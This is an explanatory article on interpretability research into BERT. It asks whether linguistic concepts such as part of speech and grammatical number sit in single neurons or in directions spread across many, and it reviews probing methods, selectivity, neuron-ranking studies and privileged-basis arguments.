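# Does BERT store linguistic concepts in single neurons or in directions spread across them?

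## Neurons, directions and rotations in BERT

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a language model that Google released in 2018. It turns each word, or piece of a word, in a passage into a long list of numbers. People then train small programs on those numbers to answer questions, classify reviews or label the parts of a sentence. Although BERT learned from text without grammatical labels, a simple classifier can determine from the numbers whether a word is a noun or a verb, singular or plural, past or present.

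Researchers disagree about how the numbers hold this information. Some have found that a small share of the numbers is enough to predict a grammatical label. Others have recovered the label from a weighted sum of hundreds of numbers, few of which mean much alone. Comparing these findings requires defining some terms, partly because researchers use "neuron" in more than one sense.

### The layout of BERT-base

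Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained the model mainly by having it predict hidden words. They split text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of 30,000, and picked 15% of the tokens in each passage at random for the model to predict from the context on both sides. They replaced 80% of the picked tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and left the other 10% unchanged. They did not always use the mask symbol because it does not appear when the model is later adapted to a task. They also trained the model to predict whether one stretch of text really followed another. The training text consisted of books (800 million words) and the English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words).

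BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, has 110 million parameters. Its embedding layer gives each token a vector of 768 numbers, which twelve further layers then revise in turn. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state, and each of the 768 numbers is a coordinate. Counting the output of the embedding layer, every token has 13 hidden states.

Each of the twelve layers has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so the vector for "bank" can reflect a nearby "river". A feed-forward block then processes each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers into 3,072, passes each through an activation function (a fixed non-linear curve), and compresses the result back to 768. The 3,072 intermediate values are the feed-forward units. They exist only inside the layer, and the next layer receives the 768 coordinates.

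BERT also places a classification token, CLS, at the front of every input. It doesn't correspond to any word. BERT uses the token's final hidden state to predict whether the second text followed the first, and people who adapt BERT to tasks such as sentiment classification attach their classifier to the same state. Researchers studying a property of a whole sentence may therefore examine only CLS, while those studying part of speech examine the hidden states of the words themselves. Devlin and colleagues caution that without task-specific training, the CLS vector is not a meaningful representation of the sentence.

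Studies that rank neurons by how much they seem to matter for a label treat a neuron as one coordinate of the hidden state. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) defines a neuron as one dimension of a representation, even when that representation is the output of a whole Transformer layer. By this definition, BERT-base has 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021), a survey from the same group, uses a looser definition that includes the output of any component, so the 64 output values of an attention head also count as neurons.

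*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) uses "neuron" more narrowly, only for axes that the architecture makes special. That includes the units of a Transformer's feed-forward block but not the coordinates of the vector passed from layer to layer. Applying this definition to BERT requires deciding whether its hidden-state coordinates are special. Below, "neuron" means any hidden-state coordinate, as in the ranking studies, whether or not it is special. The 3,072 values inside each layer's feed-forward block are called "feed-forward units".

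### Three claims about where a concept sits

A concept, in this literature, is a group of words that share some linguistic property: plural nouns, gerunds, names of cities. To state where BERT keeps one, it helps to write the hidden state as h = (h₁, h₂, …, h₇₆₈). A direction is a set of 768 weights w, and reading the hidden state along that direction means computing the weighted sum

w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₇₆₈h₇₆₈.

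A single neuron is a direction with one weight of 1 and all the others 0. A subspace is the set of all combinations of a few directions, and its dimension is the number of those directions that are independent. Distinguishing singular from plural might need only one direction, but part of speech is likely to need a subspace of several dimensions because it has dozens of tags.

Three different claims can then hide behind a sentence such as "BERT has neurons for number":

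1. One neuron carries the concept. A single coordinate runs high for plural nouns and low for singular ones, and the other 767 add little.
2. A small subset of neurons carries it. No single coordinate will do, but twenty of them together will.
3. A direction with weight on most neurons carries it. Each coordinate holds a sliver of the information, and only the weighted sum is informative.

Sajjad and colleagues use "focused neurons" for neurons that each learn a single concept and "group neurons" for several that represent a concept in combination. Elhage and colleagues make a similar distinction based on weights. They call a representation basis-aligned if every concept's direction has a single non-zero weight, and partially basis-aligned if most of the weights are zero. Both arrangements count here as neuron-aligned encoding, and a direction or subspace with weight on many neurons counts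 as distributed encoding.

Durrani and colleagues report that about 400 of the 9,984 neurons predict part of speech almost as well as all of them do. This result neither shows that any single neuron stands for nouns nor rules out a distributed encoding. Information can be repeated across neurons, and a sample of neurons from a distributed pattern may be enough to recognise the pattern.

"Carries" is also ambiguous. Most of the evidence concerns only whether an observer can read the concept from certain neurons. To find out whether BERT itself relies on those neurons when it predicts a word, researchers have to alter them and check whether its output changes.

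### Probes and selectivity

Researchers usually read a concept with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a linguistic label from the frozen model's hidden states. A linear probe uses a separate set of weights for each label to compute a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates, then adds a constant. It picks the label with the highest total.

High probe accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model represents a concept, because a probe with enough capacity can memorise the tag for each word. If the hidden state is enough to identify the word, the probe can learn word by word that "table" is a noun and "eat" a verb, even if the model doesn't represent nouns as a category. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. They drew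 the random tags from the same 45 as the real ones, in roughly the same proportions. A probe can only learn the random tags by memorising which one goes with each word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

They tried this on ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with an extra non-linear layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 4.5. This difference in selectivity is a good reason to prefer linear probes, and Durrani and colleagues cite it for their own choice of a linear probe.

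Hewitt and Liang also restricted the linear probe to at most ten directions. Accuracy hardly changed (97.0%) and selectivity rose to 33.0. A ten-dimensional subspace of ELMo's 1,000-odd coordinates was therefore enough to predict part of speech. But each of the ten directions may have weight on every coordinate, so the concept could still be spread across all the neurons.

### Why a linear probe cannot settle the matter

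Suppose hidden states had only two coordinates, and the two classes were singular and plural nouns. In one model the concept lies along (1, 0), so plural nouns scatter around the point (1, 0) and singular nouns around (−1, 0). In another model it lies along (0.7, 0.7), so plurals scatter around that point and singulars around (−0.7, −0.7). Using 0.7 (more exactly 0.707) keeps the distance between the two centres the same in both models. If the scatter is normally distributed and independent on each coordinate, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the classes are equally common, the best possible accuracies are as follows.

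| Concept lies along | Linear probe on both coordinates | First coordinate alone | Second coordinate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 97.7% | 97.7% | 50% |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 97.7% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

The linear probe scores the same in both models. In the first it puts all its weight on one coordinate, and in the second it weights the two equally and gets exactly the same separation. Only the single-coordinate columns differ. In the first model, one coordinate predicts the concept perfectly and the other is useless, while in the second, both are mediocre predictors.

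The second model is the first one rotated by 45 degrees. Similarly, a random rotation in 768 dimensions replaces each coordinate with a random mixture of the old ones and preserves every distance and angle between hidden states. If R is the rotation, a probe with weights Rw on the rotated states Rh computes (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h, the same value as before the rotation. The best linear probe on the full hidden state therefore has the same accuracy after any rotation, on both real and random labels, and so the same selectivity. Neither score can be used to distinguish a neuron-aligned encoding from a distributed one. To distinguish them, researchers have to limit the probe to a few coordinates, look at how its weights spread over the neurons, or compare the original axes with rotated ones.

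Reading only one coordinate loses little in two dimensions, but the loss grows with the number of coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) point out in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that a direction not specially aligned with any axis contributes roughly 1/√d of its size to each of d coordinates. For d = 768 that is about 0.036, and with the same scatter as in the table, one coordinate would separate singular from plural 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

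Subsets of neurons are much more accurate than single neurons, even when the concept is spread perfectly evenly. Under the same assumptions, any 77 coordinates (a tenth of the total) reach 74% accuracy. If the scatter is tighter (standard deviation 0.2), those 77 reach 94%, while a single coordinate reaches only 57%. Both a neuron-aligned encoding and a strong distributed one would therefore give good accuracy from a small subset. That accuracy starts to favour neuron alignment when the chosen neurons clearly beat an equal number of random neurons, or an equal number of rotated axes chosen just as carefully.

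### Two senses of "privileged"

Comparing the original axes with rotated ones tests for a privileged basis. A basis is a set of axes for describing the hidden state, and it is privileged if the architecture or training makes those axes differ systematically from randomly rotated ones. Elhage and colleagues introduced the distinction in their work on toy models, using the example of word embeddings, the vectors that some language systems store for each word. Applying a random invertible transformation to the embeddings and undoing it in the next set of weights leaves the model's behavior unchanged, so nothing marks the original axes as special.

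An activation function applied to each coordinate separately removes this freedom to rotate the axes, because a nonlinear function gives a different result once a rotation has mixed the coordinates. BERT's feed-forward units pass through such a function, but its hidden-state coordinates do not. The main operation in BERT that treats hidden-state coordinates individually is LayerNorm, a rescaling step whose effect on the axes is a separate question.

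A layer can have privileged axes without its concepts aligning with them. Elhage and colleagues call privilege a minimal condition for the question of alignment to make sense, and they show small networks that represent more concepts in a layer than it has neurons, so some concepts have to share neurons. The privileged axes can also be directions other than the neurons. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, built small image networks whose activation function acted along directions other than the coordinate axes. After training, the networks' internal vectors clustered around those directions and showed no alignment with the coordinate axes.

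*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two senses in which a model's axes can be privileged. An axis can be privileged because it recurs, meaning that a coordinate with much the same pattern of responses appears when the model is retrained from a different random start or when a different model is trained. It can also be privileged because it matches a human concept, such as number agreement or sentiment. Testing for recurrence requires two systems to compare but no view about meaning, whereas testing for a match with a concept requires labels but only one model.

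A coordinate can recur across training runs without representing a concept, since every run might produce one that responds to the same odd mixture of commas, surnames and rare verbs. It can also represent a concept without recurring, because one run might put plural nouns on a single neuron while the next represents them with a direction spread across several neurons.

Axes can also recur only partly across separately trained networks, as two studies of vision networks illustrate. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) randomly rotated a trained layer, froze it and retrained the layers after it. The retrained layers could not make up for the rotation, so the axes evidently mattered. Yet when they matched the neurons of two independently trained networks as well as they could, the correlation was far from perfect, and for most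 network widths it was lower than between two untrained networks. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the axes of separately trained vision networks align better than chance, based on a test that gradually rotates one network's axes towards a random basis. The two results are compatible, because axes can agree more than rotated ones would and still be far from identical. Neither result carries over directly to BERT, because Brown and colleagues applied their rotation just before an activation function, and BERT's hidden-state coordinates do not pass through one.

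There are two competing views of how BERT stores linguistic concepts. One is that training places them on particular neurons, so that one neuron or a small set is enough to read a concept and the remaining neurons add little. The other is that concepts lie along directions with weight on hundreds of neurons. If the second view is right and the neuron axes are also arbitrary, a neuron is no more closely tied to a concept than a randomly drawn axis is.

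## Neuron-ranking probes and the small sets they find

The main evidence that BERT stores linguistic concepts in individual neurons comes from studies that rank its neurons. Researchers train a probe to predict a linguistic label, use it to rank the neurons by importance, and count how many of the top-ranked neurons are enough to predict the label. The counts are small compared with the size of the model. How much they show about BERT depends on how the researchers ranked the neurons and how well a different set would have predicted the label.

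### Linguistic correlation analysis

The figure of 400 neurons out of 9,984 comes from a method called linguistic correlation analysis. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues developed it in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) for translation systems and language models built from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. Durrani and colleagues then applied it to BERT.

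They first ran labelled text through the frozen model and recorded the hidden states. For each word, they joined all 13 hidden states into one list of 9,984 numbers. When BERT split a word into pieces, they used the values for the last piece.

They then trained a linear probe on these lists. The probe has a set of weights θₜ for each label t. Given a word's list of values z, it assigns label t the probability

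P(t | z) = exp(θₜ·z) / Σₛ exp(θₛ·z),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the labels. Training looks for the weights that minimise

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | zᵢ) + λ₁‖θ‖₁ + λ₂‖θ‖₂²,

where tᵢ is the correct label of word i. The first term is small when the probe gives the correct labels a high probability. The other two are penalties on large weights: ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, ‖θ‖₂² is the sum of their squares, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each counts. Statisticians call this combination an elastic net.

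The absolute penalty drives many weights to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of neurons. Used alone, it tends to keep one neuron from a group that carries the same information and drop the rest. The squared penalty counteracts this by favouring weights spread across the group. Suppose two neurons always have the same value. A weight of 1 on one and 0 on the other gives the same predictions as a weight of 0.5 on each, and the absolute weights sum to 1 in both cases. But the squares sum to 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the squared penalty is lower when both neurons are used. Dalvi and colleagues wanted both effects because they expected a network to contain some neurons devoted to a single property and some groups that represent a property together.

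The absolute penalty also biases the probe toward the neuron axes. A direction of length 1 that lies along a single neuron has absolute weights that sum to 1. If a direction of the same length spreads its weight evenly over 768 neurons, they sum to √768, or about 27.7. The squared penalty is the same for both. So the absolute penalty pushes the probe toward solutions with few neurons, whether or not the neuron axes have any special role in BERT.

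To turn the weights into a ranking, the researchers sort the neurons by absolute weight separately for each label. They start the list with the top neurons that make up a small percentage of each label's total weight, then raise the percentage step by step, adding the neurons that newly qualify. Suppose four neurons A, B, C and D have absolute weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1 for nouns, and 1, 1, 2 and 6 for verbs. At 50% of the weight, A is enough for nouns and D for verbs, so A and D come first. At 80%, nouns also need B and verbs also need C, so B and C come next. A neuron can therefore rank high because it matters for one label, even if it is useless for all the others.

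The ranking depends on λ₁ and λ₂, which the researchers have to choose. Dalvi and colleagues did this by hand. On English part-of-speech tags, their probe scored 94.01% without penalties and 93.40% with both set to 0.00001, the value they adopted. Setting λ₁ to 0.01 cut the accuracy to about 48%. Durrani and colleagues automated the choice by training a probe for each pair of penalties and computing

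S = 0.5 (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 (A_none − A_λ).

Here A_top is the probe's accuracy when all but the top-ranked 20% of neurons are set to zero, and A_bottom is the same for the bottom 20%. A_none is the accuracy of a probe trained without penalties, and A_λ is the accuracy with the penalties under test. A high score means the top neurons give much higher accuracy than the bottom ones and the penalties lower accuracy only slightly.

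The last step is to find a minimal set of neurons. Durrani and colleagues trained a new probe on the top-ranked neurons alone, adding 1% of the network (about 100 neurons) at a time, until its accuracy was within half a percentage point of that of a probe trained on all the neurons.

### The minimal sets for BERT

Durrani and colleagues ran this procedure on four tasks. Two were labeling words by part of speech and by kind of meaning, such as location or event (semantic tagging). The third was chunking, which marks where phrases begin and continue. The fourth and hardest was predicting supertags from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG), which describe how each word combines with others in the sentence. There are 1,272 of these tags, and assigning them correctly is almost equivalent to parsing the sentence.

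| Task | Tags | Neurons in minimal set | Accuracy, all neurons | Accuracy, minimal set | Selectivity, all neurons | Selectivity, minimal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 44 | 400 (4%) | 96.04% | 95.86% | 14.45 | 31.68 |
| Semantic tags | 73 | 400 (4%) | 92.09% | 92.12% | 5.77 | 27.17 |
| Chunking | 22 | 1,000 (10%) | 95.01% | 94.99% | 16.30 | 29.19 |
| CCG supertags | 1,272 | 1,500 (15%) | 92.16% | 92.36% | 7.33 | 15.06 |

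With a looser threshold of two points, the sets shrank further, to 250 neurons for part of speech (93.70%) and 698 for CCG supertags (91.73%).

The percentages make these sets look smaller than they are, because each is a share of the neurons in all 13 hidden states. Four hundred neurons is more than half of the 768 in a single hidden state, and the sets for chunking and CCG each have more than 768. But the 400 neurons for part of speech distinguish 44 tags, which is about nine neurons per tag if no two tags share any.

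Selectivity rises sharply when the probe uses only the minimal set, because the probe gets worse at predicting random tags. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy shows that the part-of-speech probe predicted 81.6% of the random tags with all 9,984 neurons and 64.2% with 400. Durrani and colleagues take this as a sign that the selected neurons reflect the linguistic task and leave less room for memorising words. But any smaller probe would memorise less, and the probe on 400 neurons has 17,600 weights for this task, compared with about 439,000 for the full probe. Durrani and colleagues measured selectivity for all the neurons and for the selected ones, and a random set of 400 might have shown a similar rise.

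Memorising each word's most common tag also gives a high score on this task. In the earlier translation study by Dalvi and colleagues, this method scored 91.6% for English, compared with 93.5% for a probe on the translation model's neurons.

### Zeroing neurons and retraining on them

To check their rankings, Durrani and colleagues took the probe they had trained on all the neurons and set 80% of its inputs to zero, keeping either the top-ranked 20%, a random 20% or the bottom-ranked 20%. The results for BERT were as follows.

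| Task | All neurons | Top 20% | Random 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.04% | 90.16% | 28.45% | 16.86% |
| Semantic tags | 92.09% | 84.32% | 64.28% | 59.02% |
| Chunking | 95.01% | 89.01% | 75.83% | 66.82% |
| CCG supertags | 92.16% | 75.13% | 71.11% | 59.13% |

For part of speech, the difference between top and random neurons is very large, but it isn't strong evidence for neuron alignment because it doesn't show that random neurons hold little information about the tags. The probe's weights are fitted to the full set of neurons and stay the same when most of them are set to zero. If a neuron's value is usually about 2 and its weight for nouns is 1, setting it to zero lowers the noun score by about 2 for most words, and the probe may then choose the wrong tag even though the remaining neurons are informative.

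In Durrani and colleagues' own results, the old probe scored 90.16% with the top 20% of neurons (about 2,000), while a new probe trained on only the top 400 scored 95.86%. Random neurons would presumably also have done better with a new probe, but Durrani and colleagues retrained only on neurons from the top of the ranking. The search for λ₁ and λ₂ had also favored values that gave a wide gap between the top and bottom 20%, so finding such a gap afterwards is a weak check of the ranking.

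On CCG supertags, random neurons came within about four points of the top-ranked ones even without retraining. Durrani and colleagues suggest that information for a complex task is spread more widely across the network, which makes it redundant. The penalties may also have contributed, because a stronger absolute penalty concentrates the probe's weights on fewer neurons and makes it less accurate without them. In their search, they selected λ₁ = 0.001 for part of speech and 0.00001 for CCG. The penalties can't be the full explanation, though, because the semantic-tag probe had the same ones as the part-of-speech probe and still scored 64.28% with random neurons.

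### The most distributed of four models

Durrani and colleagues compared BERT with XLNet (a Transformer of the same size that learned to predict words in varying orders), ELMo, and a Transformer version of ELMo. They judged BERT the most distributed of the four for every property they studied. They describe information in all these models as "massively distributed", but note that a small number of neurons can be enough for a task.

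One reason for this judgement was that BERT's top neurons came from every layer, while those in the other models tended to come from fewer layers for a given task. BERT's middle layers supplied the most neurons for semantic tags, and its final layers supplied the most for CCG supertags.

The other reason was that each BERT neuron tended to be used for several part-of-speech tags, which makes it harder to say that a top-ranked BERT neuron stands for nouns or for verbs. BERT and XLNet both needed 400 neurons for part of speech, but each tag used far fewer of them in XLNet, so XLNet's neurons were more exclusive to particular tags.

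The number of neurons needed also varied between tags. In all four models, interjections and the word "to" needed few, while plural proper nouns needed many. Dalvi and colleagues similarly found that verbs and locations involved more neurons than conjunctions and determiners in their LSTM models. This is unsurprising, since a probe can tag "to" by recognising a single word but has to recognise thousands of different proper nouns.

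The ablation results are less consistent about which model is the most distributed. Durrani and colleagues suggest, for CCG, that good accuracy from random neurons is a sign of spread-out information. By that measure, XLNet looks more distributed than BERT on part of speech (58.17% against 28.45%), but BERT looks more distributed on CCG supertags (71.11% against 63.71%). Their conclusion about BERT is based on the spread across layers and labels, and may not hold for other measures of distribution.

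### Choosing neurons by how well they predict

A neuron's weight in a probe is an imperfect guide to its importance. If one neuron's values vary ten times as widely as another's, it needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect on the prediction. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, also point out that weights are sensitive to the penalties used in training the probe and to correlations between neurons. They therefore chose neurons by how well they predict the label as a set.

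Trying every set is impossible, because 768 neurons have 2⁷⁶⁸ subsets. A greedy search is more manageable. It picks the best single neuron, then the neuron that adds the most to the first, and so on. But if every candidate set needs its own probe, choosing 50 neurons still takes about 37,000 probes for one linguistic property.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoided this with a probe based on the normal distribution. For each value v of a property, such as past tense, they described the hidden states of the words with that value by a mean μᵥ and a covariance matrix Σᵥ, which records how each neuron varies and how it varies with every other. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of v for a new word:

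P(v | h) = p(h | v) p(v) / Σᵤ p(h | u) p(u),

where p(v) is how common the value is and the sum runs over all the values. To get the probe for a subset of neurons, one deletes the entries of μᵥ and the rows and columns of Σᵥ that belong to the other neurons. For a normal distribution, this gives the same result as fitting the smaller model from scratch. One fit therefore supplies a suitable probe for every subset, and there is no need to feed zeros to a probe that expects something else.

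They scored each subset by normalised mutual information, which is the share of the initial uncertainty about the label that the neurons remove:

[H(V) − H(V | h_C)] / H(V).

H(V) is the uncertainty (entropy) of the label before seeing the neurons, and H(V | h_C) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the neurons in set C. A score of 0 means the neurons give no information about the label, and 1 means they determine it completely. Accuracy can mislead here. The probe scored slightly over 65% on Latin, but always guessing the most common value does equally well.

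They applied the method to 36 languages, using the final layer of multilingual BERT, which was trained on text in many languages. They compared it with fastText, an older system that gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For properties such as tense, case and number, about 35 of BERT's 768 neurons were enough on average to reach a reasonable level of information, and adding more helped less and less. FastText needed about 10. With two neurons, fastText's score was 0.306, around twice BERT's, but with 50 neurons the gap was only 0.053.

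Some properties needed very few neurons in BERT too. A plot of the two best neurons for English tense largely separates past from present. Overall, though, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues described BERT's grammatical information as more dispersed than fastText's, because extracting it took more neurons and each neuron added after the first few helped BERT more than fastText.

The counts of 35 and 400 neurons aren't directly comparable because the two studies measured different things. Durrani and colleagues needed enough neurons to separate 44 tags and nearly match the full probe. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues considered one property at a time, often with only two or three values, and looked for the point where adding more neurons helped little. Their probe can also draw curved boundaries between values, so it can extract more from a given set of neurons than a linear probe can.

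The method's weakness is that it assumes hidden states follow a normal distribution, which they don't. When Torroba Hennigen and colleagues kept adding neurons, the estimated information eventually fell. True information can't fall when a neuron is added, so the fit must have been getting worse. They therefore reported the best estimate for any subset of the neurons chosen so far, which gives a lower bound on the information present.

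### A probe that copes with missing neurons

In *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022), Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues dropped the assumption that neuron activations are normally distributed. They trained a linear probe while repeatedly hiding different subsets of its inputs, so that one set of weights would work reasonably well whichever neurons were available.

In their model the subset C is a latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity to average over. The probability of a label π is the sum over all subsets of P(π | C, h) P(C). With 2⁷⁶⁸ subsets, nobody can compute this sum. They instead maximised a lower bound on its logarithm,

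E_q[log P(π, C | h)] + H(q),

where q is a distribution over subsets that the training also adjusts, and E_q is the average over subsets drawn from it. H(q) is the entropy of q, which is higher when q covers many subsets. They approximated the average with five sampled subsets at a time. In one version, each neuron is in or out by its own weighted coin flip. In the other, called conditional Poisson, the procedure first draws the size of the subset and then its members. The linear probe of Dalvi and colleagues is the special case in which every neuron is always present.

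Stańczak and colleagues compared the probes on multilingual BERT, using 29 combinations of a language and a grammatical property. On random subsets of between 10 and 250 neurons, the conditional Poisson probe beat the ordinary linear probe at least 99% of the time. The ordinary probe was better with all 768 neurons (0.78 against 0.71 in normalised mutual information). On large subsets, the normal-distribution probe gave high probability to wrong answers, which made its scores heavily negative.

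For six of the combinations, they also trained a new probe for each random subset. Durrani and colleagues did not make this comparison, although here it is made on a different version of BERT and for grammatical properties rather than part-of-speech tags.

| Normalised mutual information | 10 random neurons | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | All 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New probe for each subset (six combinations) | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
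| Linear probe trained on all neurons, the rest set to zero (29 combinations) | −0.28 | −0.18 | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The rows cover different combinations, but this probably explains little of the gap. The conditional Poisson probe, using 250 neurons, scored 0.54 on all 29 combinations and 0.58 on the six. With a new probe, 250 neurons picked at random give about 86% of the information that all 768 give. With an old probe and zeros for the missing neurons, the score is 0.24, and for 100 neurons or fewer it is negative, which is worse than guessing from how common each label is. So the 28.45% that Durrani and colleagues obtained from random neurons on part of speech probably reflects the zeroing more than the neurons.

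Stańczak and colleagues also compared the 30 most informative neurons for number across languages, and found more overlap between English, Russian, Polish, Portuguese and Arabic than expected by chance. This suggests that multilingual BERT represents number similarly in these languages. It doesn't show that number is stored in particular neurons, because if two languages use the same direction, the coordinates with the largest weights will be the same for both, whichever axes are used.

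### Why many small sets will do

If random neurons are also informative, the top-ranked set may be one of many that would work. Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, found this in RoBERTa, a model with almost the same design as BERT but trained on more data. They ranked its neurons by linguistic correlation analysis for a chunking task, in which the probe decides whether a word begins, continues or ends a phrase, or forms one by itself. They then trained new probes on the top, random and bottom neurons. All three sets scored almost the same, and 20–30% of the neurons were enough to match the full probe.

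In the chunking results for BERT, by contrast, the bottom 20% of neurons scored 66.82% and the top 20% scored 89.01%. The models, chunk labels and treatment of the probe all differ between the two sets of results. Those of Arps and colleagues are a better guide to what each set of neurons contains, because they retrained their probes. They concluded that RoBERTa's syntactic information is heavily distributed across neurons.

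Arps and colleagues also trained the probe on text in which they had replaced a third of the words with others that occur in the same grammatical context. The resulting sentences are grammatical but make little sense. When they ranked the neurons again, only 25.4% of the top tenth were the same as before (10% would be expected by chance). They interpret this as evidence that different neurons capture syntax and meaning. Many neurons may instead be nearly interchangeable, so that a modest change in the data can reorder them. Ranking the neurons on two separate samples of normal text would help distinguish these explanations.

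Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of duplication directly in BERT and XLNet in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*. They estimated that 85% of the neurons across the network are redundant, and that at least 92% can be removed for a particular task. Their procedure for adapting the models to new tasks kept 97% of the original performance with at most 10% of the neurons.

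When neurons are redundant, a minimal set for predicting a concept can be far smaller than the full set that carries information about it. Suppose 300 neurons all carry information about whether a noun is plural, and any 20 of them are enough to predict it. A ranking study will correctly report a set of 20, but the other 280 also carry the information, and a second study with slightly different data could find 20 different neurons.

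Matton and de Oliveira (2019), in *Emergent Properties of Finetuned Language Representation Models*, used probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the final hidden state of BERT-base's CLS token. With the model frozen, a probe scored 88.0% using all 768 neurons, 77.4% using the best five and 67.0% using the best one. After they fine-tuned BERT, training the whole model further on the task, a single neuron scored 93.7%, the same as all 768 together.

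Around 7% of the neurons, or more than 50, each scored above 93% alone. Fine-tuning had made sentiment easy to read from any one of dozens of neurons, so the best neuron's score is not evidence of a single sentiment neuron.

Topic labels were less concentrated. For news articles in four categories, the frozen model's best neuron scored 43.5% and its best five scored 70.3%, compared with 90.4% for all its neurons. For encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, the best five scored 53.67%, compared with 99.02% for all neurons. These frozen-model results fit a distributed encoding better than a neuron-aligned one.

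Ranking studies of BERT and other embeddings have continued. *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (2025) examines how individual coordinates respond to each of ten linguistic features, using a dataset designed to isolate them. It takes the earlier ranking studies as evidence that linguistic attributes often sit in "focal dimensions". *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) looks for neurons that help distinguish AI-written from human-written text. A probe with an absolute penalty selects neurons from the CLS states of all twelve layers, and a second probe with a squared penalty is then fitted to the selected neurons. This second fit gives a fairer estimate of what those neurons contain, but the selection still depends on the absolute penalty and therefore on the choice of axes.

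### The missing comparison with rotated axes

All these methods compare some neurons with others. Top-ranked neurons should outperform random ones even if the neuron axes are arbitrary, because a random direction will have more weight on some coordinates than on others, and a good ranking will find those coordinates. Pairing one method's ranking with another method's probe can help show which ranking is better, but both rankings still order the same neurons.

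None of the comparisons above replaces the neurons with randomly rotated axes. To run this control, one would apply a random rotation to BERT's hidden states, repeat the entire procedure on the new coordinates, including the search for penalties, and count how many coordinates are needed to match the full probe. If part of speech took 2,000 rotated axes, the 400-neuron result would be good evidence of neuron alignment, but if 400 were enough, it would be no evidence.

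In their earlier LSTM study, Dalvi and colleagues looked for neurons that recur across networks. They trained several networks on the same task, with different data and random initializations, and ranked each neuron by its strongest correlation with any neuron in another network. Some neurons that tracked a word's position in the sentence ranked high both by this method and by linguistic correlation analysis. But an LSTM, unlike BERT, applies activation functions to the coordinates of its state, so the result may not hold for BERT's hidden states.

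Matton and de Oliveira came closest to using rotated axes. They computed the principal components of BERT's CLS states. These are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the states vary along them, and each can have weight on every neuron. Probes on the leading components outperformed probes on the same number of randomly chosen neurons, even when the components came from Wikipedia sentences and the labels from a different kind of text.

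In the fine-tuned models, five principal components did about as well as the five best neurons. On the four news categories, for example, the components lost 0.35 points relative to the full set and the neurons lost 0.4. But principal components are a special choice of axes, and Matton and de Oliveira selected them by variance, without labels, while selecting the neurons by task accuracy. Testing whether the neurons are special would have required comparing the five best neurons with the five best of 768 randomly rotated axes, chosen with the same labels and the same greedy search.

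## Tests of the rankings by exchanged probes and interventions

Ranking studies usually use the same probe to rank the neurons and to measure how well the top-ranked neurons predict the label. A high score can then come from a good ranking or just from a good probe. It also doesn't show whether BERT uses the information that the probe reads from its hidden states. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, examined both problems in multilingual BERT. They exchanged probes between rankings, then altered the top-ranked neurons to see how the model's output changed.

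They worked with nine languages (Arabic, Bulgarian, English, Finnish, French, Hindi, Russian, Spanish and Turkish) and 13 grammatical attributes, including number, gender, tense, case and part of speech. Some attributes don't exist in every language or have too few examples, so using hidden states from layers 2, 7 and 12 gave 156 configurations of language, attribute and layer. Each ranking covers the 768 neurons of a single layer, not all 9,984. They dropped labels that occurred with fewer than 100 distinct words, which removed mostly function words and made it harder for a probe to succeed by memorising.

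### A ranking without a probe

Antverg and Belinkov compared three rankings. The linear ranking, like that of Durrani and colleagues, uses the weights of a linear probe, but it sorts neurons by their average absolute weight over all the labels. The Gaussian ranking is the greedy selection of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, which uses a probe based on the normal distribution. Antverg and Belinkov's own ranking, Probeless, needs no probe.

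To compute it, they average the hidden states of all the words with label z, which gives a mean vector q(z). The score of neuron j is the sum of the absolute differences between its means over all pairs of labels:

rⱼ = Σ |qⱼ(z) − qⱼ(z′)|.

If an attribute has only two labels, the score is the gap between the two class means. A neuron that averages 0.8 for plural nouns and 0.3 for singular ones scores 0.5.

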